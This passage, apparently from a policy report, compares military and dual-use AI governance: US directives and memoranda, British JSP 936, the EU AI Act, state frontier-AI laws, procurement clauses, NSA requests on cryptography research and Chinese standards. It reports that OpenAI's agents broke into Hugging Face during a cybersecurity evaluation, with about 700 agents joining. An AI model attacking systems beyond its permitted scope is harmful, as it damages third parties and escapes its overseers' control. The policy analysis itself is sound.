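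Analysts disagreed about how much the directive should change. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favoured tighter definitions within the existing framework. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* wanted the directive to cover any software that can select targets and direct an attack, not just the drone or missile that carries it out. That would close part of the gap for frontier AI. But CSIS also thought the United States was moving too slowly and should start experimenting with autonomy in training exercises. Together, its recommendations would put more systems under review and increase the pressure to approve them.

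The 90 days ran out on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it may have issued one without releasing it publicly. Congress could also write its own rules. A Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but that approval did not make them law.

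Trump's memorandum is more specific about suppliers than about weapons. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of a military AI system, disable it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year but must report each one to the White House within 30 days. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says observers largely saw the termination rule as a response to the Pentagon's legal battle over usage limits.

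The wording leaves unclear whether the Pentagon can let OpenAI block requests. OpenAI runs the safety checks around its models on the Pentagon's classified networks, which may give it the means to do so. If the phrase about the government's knowledge and approval applies to every part of the rule, the Pentagon can allow OpenAI to block requests. If it applies only to changing a model, the company may have to give up any power to block them.

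Either way, the penalty falls on a supplier that restricts the government. The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties but sets no penalty for failing to do so. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accused the administration of paying "lip service" to these protections. Companies have reason to take the threat to their contracts seriously. Former officials warned that the Anthropic ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*, 2026).

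### Britain's rules on dependable AI

Britain's Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It covers every kind of AI the ministry develops, buys or uses, from the first idea to disposal. A chatbot that summarises intelligence would fall under the British rules but not the American directive.

Each major part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. Project teams have to assess ethical risks as well as safety, and the riskiest proposals go to senior officials or ministers. Existing safety rules still apply, so the developers of an AI system for an aircraft have to satisfy the Military Aviation Authority. Suppliers have to comply if their contracts require it.

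The British rules are broader than the American ones but no more independent, since the ministry both writes them and decides whether its own projects comply. Officials signed off the Nimrod safety case without examining it properly, and requiring more documents would not prevent that. As in the United States, the public can read the rules but sees little of the individual decisions.

### The EU AI Act and models sold for both uses

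The European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The main reasons in its preamble are that national security remains the responsibility of each member state, and that legislators thought international law was a better framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

The exclusion depends on the use rather than the product. Suppose a French company sells a program that finds people in drone footage:

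- If it sells the program only to the army, the Act does not apply.
- If it sells the same program to the army and to mountain rescue teams, it must make the program comply.
- If the army buys the version made for rescue teams, the army's own use is still outside the Act.
- If the army later lends its version to the police, the police use is within the Act, and whoever uses it that way must make sure it complies.

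A company that sells to both markets therefore has to do the civilian safety work, and the military may benefit from it. But no European regulator can check whether the program is safe for choosing targets.

The exclusion refers to AI systems, but the Act has separate rules for the general-purpose models inside them. A developer that puts a powerful model on the European market must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These duties still apply if an army is also a customer. It is less clear whether they would apply to a model trained only for defence.

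### State laws on frontier AI

Three American states have turned the AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks into legal obligations. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The frameworks are public, but the incident reports are confidential, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries of them.

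New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. An Illinois law that takes effect the same day will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes this as the first such requirement in any state. Until the audits begin, state officials will depend heavily on what the companies tell them.

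California's legislators deliberately left military use out of SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But the definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. A company therefore does not have to assess the risk of a lawful U.S. air strike that its model helped to plan.

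Even without these exceptions, a state could do little to regulate the Pentagon itself. In 1920 the Supreme Court ruled that Maryland could not punish a post office driver for lacking a state driving licence, because a state may not control how federal employees do their work. The same principle would stop California from requiring its own permit for a military AI system.

State law can still affect the company that develops the model. The framework a developer publishes in California covers how it tests and protects its models generally, and the Pentagon may later use one of those models. Engineers in California who discovered a dangerous fault during development would have the same whistleblower protection whoever the customer was. An accident on a classified network would be harder to deal with, since the company could hardly send secret details to a state office.

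California is also using the courts. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. On 16 November the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The case concerns a civilian company's test, but if a court ordered OpenAI to contain its agents better, the Pentagon would receive models developed under the stricter rules. If the same thing happened in a test designed by the Pentagon, OpenAI might try to argue, as the helicopter's maker did, that it had followed the government's specifications.

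| Rule | Who checks | Main penalty | What the public can see | Does it reach military use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft certification and liability | The FAA and the courts | Loss of approval; damages | Crash reports and most court records | Mostly not |
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior Pentagon officials | The weapon cannot go ahead | The directive, but not the reviews | Yes, for some autonomous weapons |
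| JSP 936 | Ministry of Defence officials and sometimes ministers | The project does not get approval | The rules, but few decisions | Yes, for all AI |
| NSPM-11 | Heads of national security agencies | The supplier loses its contract | The memorandum, but not its classified annex | Yes, but the penalty is for suppliers |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office and national authorities | Fines | Some information about models and high-risk systems | Not if the use is exclusively military |
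| US state laws on frontier AI | State officials and, in Illinois from 2028, independent auditors | Fines | Safety frameworks, but few details of incidents | Only through the company's general practices |

### Terms in government contracts

The government can set conditions on what it buys, so it can use contracts to impose rules where state regulators cannot. If civilian agencies adopt the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon could in effect set the rules for much of the public sector. There is some evidence of this, but more evidence of the opposite.

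The Pentagon's latest guidance on buying AI, a memo of 20 October 2026, carries out rules that the White House set for all federal agencies (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Those rules, in a 2025 order from Trump and a White House memo, require language models to be truthful, to admit uncertainty and to avoid favouring an ideology. The Pentagon's memo gives buyers three templates, for choosing what a supplier must disclose, requesting it, and writing it into the contract. Compliance with the White House principles is compulsory, but each part of the Pentagon can adapt the wording to the risk.

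These terms have some bearing on safety, because an intelligence summary that admits uncertainty is safer than one that does not. But the requirements Harper describes cover documents from the supplier, not tests of how a model performs in a military task, so a supplier could meet all of them with a model that misidentifies vehicles.

The General Services Administration (GSA), a civilian agency that buys goods and services for much of the federal government, has adopted terms that are closer to a safety rule. Its AI clause took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may test a language model for safety, bias and truthfulness and may suspend its use at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem. A supplier must also tell the government within seven days about any material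 change that significantly weakens a model's safeguards.

Like Trump's June memorandum, the GSA clause lets the government, rather than the supplier, decide when to switch a model off. That could reflect influence from defence, but the White House oversees both sets of agencies and could have given them the same idea. The seven-day limit also appears in the bill that Senators Banks and Gillibrand proposed in October for the Pentagon's AI suppliers. The GSA published its clause first, so if either copied the other, the civilian rule was probably the source.

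The June memorandum also ordered a policy for governing AI in national security systems that would be consistent "to the extent appropriate" with the rules for civilian agencies. Under those rules, which the White House budget office issued in 2025 as M-25-21, an agency must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, and stop using it if it does not meet the requirements. If the new policy followed them closely, defence would adopt a civilian method along with the means of enforcing it. That qualifier, however, gives officials plenty of room to leave parts out.

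Trump's February order to stop using Anthropic's products is the clearest example of a defence decision spreading to civilian agencies, though it was a ban rather than a safety rule.

### The NSA and cryptography research

Defence agencies can also influence civilian practice through requests. In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), a Pentagon agency that makes and breaks codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. It wanted any further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies' models had found weaknesses in cryptography, which the companies had reported to the government.

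The two companies responded on 5 December with a joint statement saying that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and they did not announce a pause. The NSA therefore seems to have got part of what it wanted without a law, a contract clause or a publicly stated penalty. It is hard to tell how much the NSA influenced the companies, because they might have restricted the findings anyway.

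A close precedent dates from the 1970s, when IBM designed the cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard. The NSA persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every possible key. IBM's engineers had also discovered a powerful new way to attack ciphers and designed theirs to resist it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept the technique secret until civilian researchers found it independently and published it around 1990. Banks and other civilian users could not fully understand the choice to shorten the key or the design choices that made the cipher resist this attack.

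Secrecy lasted more than 15 years in that case because few people outside government and IBM were doing similar work. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued in December 2026 that nobody can now assume a discovery will stay in one country or a few laboratories. She favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. If she is right, a pause by two American companies would mainly delay the people who want to fix the weaknesses.

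The June memorandum also gives the NSA a more formal role. The agency's director was to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating national security AI by early October, with publication "where appropriate". The agency was to help set up joint red-team exercises with AI companies. If it publishes the methods, civilian developers could adopt them voluntarily, as civil engineers once adopted the fault tree.

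### China's shared standards and separate enforcers

China's Standardisation Law, revised in 2017, directs the state to promote suitable civilian standards in the armed forces and to convert suitable military standards for civilian use. The government's national AI plan from the same year called for common military and civilian standards for the technology.

The boundary between the military and civilian sectors is clearer for enforcement. China's Standardisation Law leaves it to the government and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, to set separate rules for how military standards are written and supervised. The Cyberspace Administration of China is the main enforcer of the civilian rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. These rules apply to services for the public, so they do not cover a model that the military uses internally.

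The civilian side has definite pass marks. Under a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, providers should keep at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first group and no more than 5 per cent of the second. Khlaaf and West criticised Western AI companies for not stating figures like these. But many of the Chinese questions concern political and other forbidden content, so a high score would be little evidence that the model could safely guide a drone.

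China has published less about its military rules. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, it proposed banning "unacceptable" weapons, which it defined by five characteristics: they are lethal, operate without any human involvement, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that go beyond human expectations. The most natural reading is that the ban covers only weapons with all five, so adding an off switch would exempt a weapon. American officials would have to review many weapons that the proposal would allow, though they could approve them.

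Chinese engineers generally trace GJB 900, China's 1990 military standard for system safety, to a version of the US military's MIL-STD-882. By that account, the written standard passed between two rival militaries, but the American officials who accept risk under it had no role in China.

Civilian models are now reaching the Chinese military too. In 2025 the military issued procurement notices for systems that used models from DeepSeek, a civilian company that lets anyone download its weights. A military user with the weights can retrain the model to refuse fewer requests, and DeepSeek could not stop this or even find out. The model's refusal rates in civilian tests might then no longer apply, and China has not published any pass marks for the military version.
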